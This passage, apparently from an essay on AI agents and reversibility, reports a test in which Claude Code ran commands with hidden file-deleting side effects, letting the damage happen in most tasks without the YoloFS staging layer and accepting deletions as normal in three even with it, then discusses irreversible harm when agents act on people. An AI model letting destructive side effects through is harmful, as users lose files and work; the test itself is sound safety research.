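Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 11 tasks. Each task asked for something routine, such as checking code for errors, but the command for it had a hidden side effect of deleting or overwriting files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 tasks. With YoloFS, it noticed the damage and restored the files in 8. In one case it remarked that deleting files "seems unusual for a linting tool", a program that should only check code. The agent treated a deviation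 from what it expected as a reason to examine and undo its own action, which is much safer than undoing somebody else's.

In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. One script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, and the agent took this for a normal part of publishing software. The real files were still intact because the changes were waiting for approval. However, the experiment didn't test whether a user would have spotted the problem, and a user who approves everything would still lose the files. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so missing files were easy to notice.

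On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it, and YoloFS cut the average number of interruptions from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. OpenAI's Codex also averaged 0.4 and completed every task, so YoloFS is not the only way to interrupt people less often. In a long test on the Linux source code, the only noticeable delay YoloFS added was 3.5 seconds to approve changes to more than 100,000 files.

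Staging also helps with the conflicts between agents and users described earlier. YoloFS records the agent's changes separately, so a user who rejects them doesn't have to restore the whole disk to an earlier state and lose unrelated work. Separate records don't determine what should happen when the user and the agent have both changed the same file.

### What nobody can undo for a person

Staging works because nothing outside the agent's copy depends on its changes until the user approves them. The agent has no such copy of a person to work on. If it shuts the gate on a student for ten minutes and her exam starts in the meantime, reopening the gate doesn't restore her chance to take it. The university can offer her another exam, but someone with the authority to do that has to approve it, and she still has to prepare twice.

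Reversing a decision may not undo its harm, even when the decision only withheld money, which seems easier to return. If an agency wrongly stops a widow's allowance and pays the arrears three months later, she may already have missed her rent and lost her flat, and the payment won't get it back. Someone can lose a job over an arrest even if the police release them the same day. People who are repeatedly singled out may also start avoiding a place, and an agent that counts only closed gates won't record their absence as a loss.

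Even small, temporary measures add up. If the agent held everyone it flagged for ten minutes, the 9,999 harmless people in the example would lose about 1,670 hours between them, or nearly 17 hours for each harmful event it caught.

The university can make the decision in stages. The agent can write down what it proposes to do and why, and the person can read this and reply before anything happens. An urgent measure can end after a few minutes unless a guard renews it, so that a mistake doesn't last until the victim finds someone to complain to. But advance notice gives a thief time to leave, and a closure that expires may reopen the path while the danger is still there. For a named emergency such as a fire, the university might reasonably skip the notice. Before stopping an allowance, the agency can nearly always ask the widow and keep paying her until she answers.
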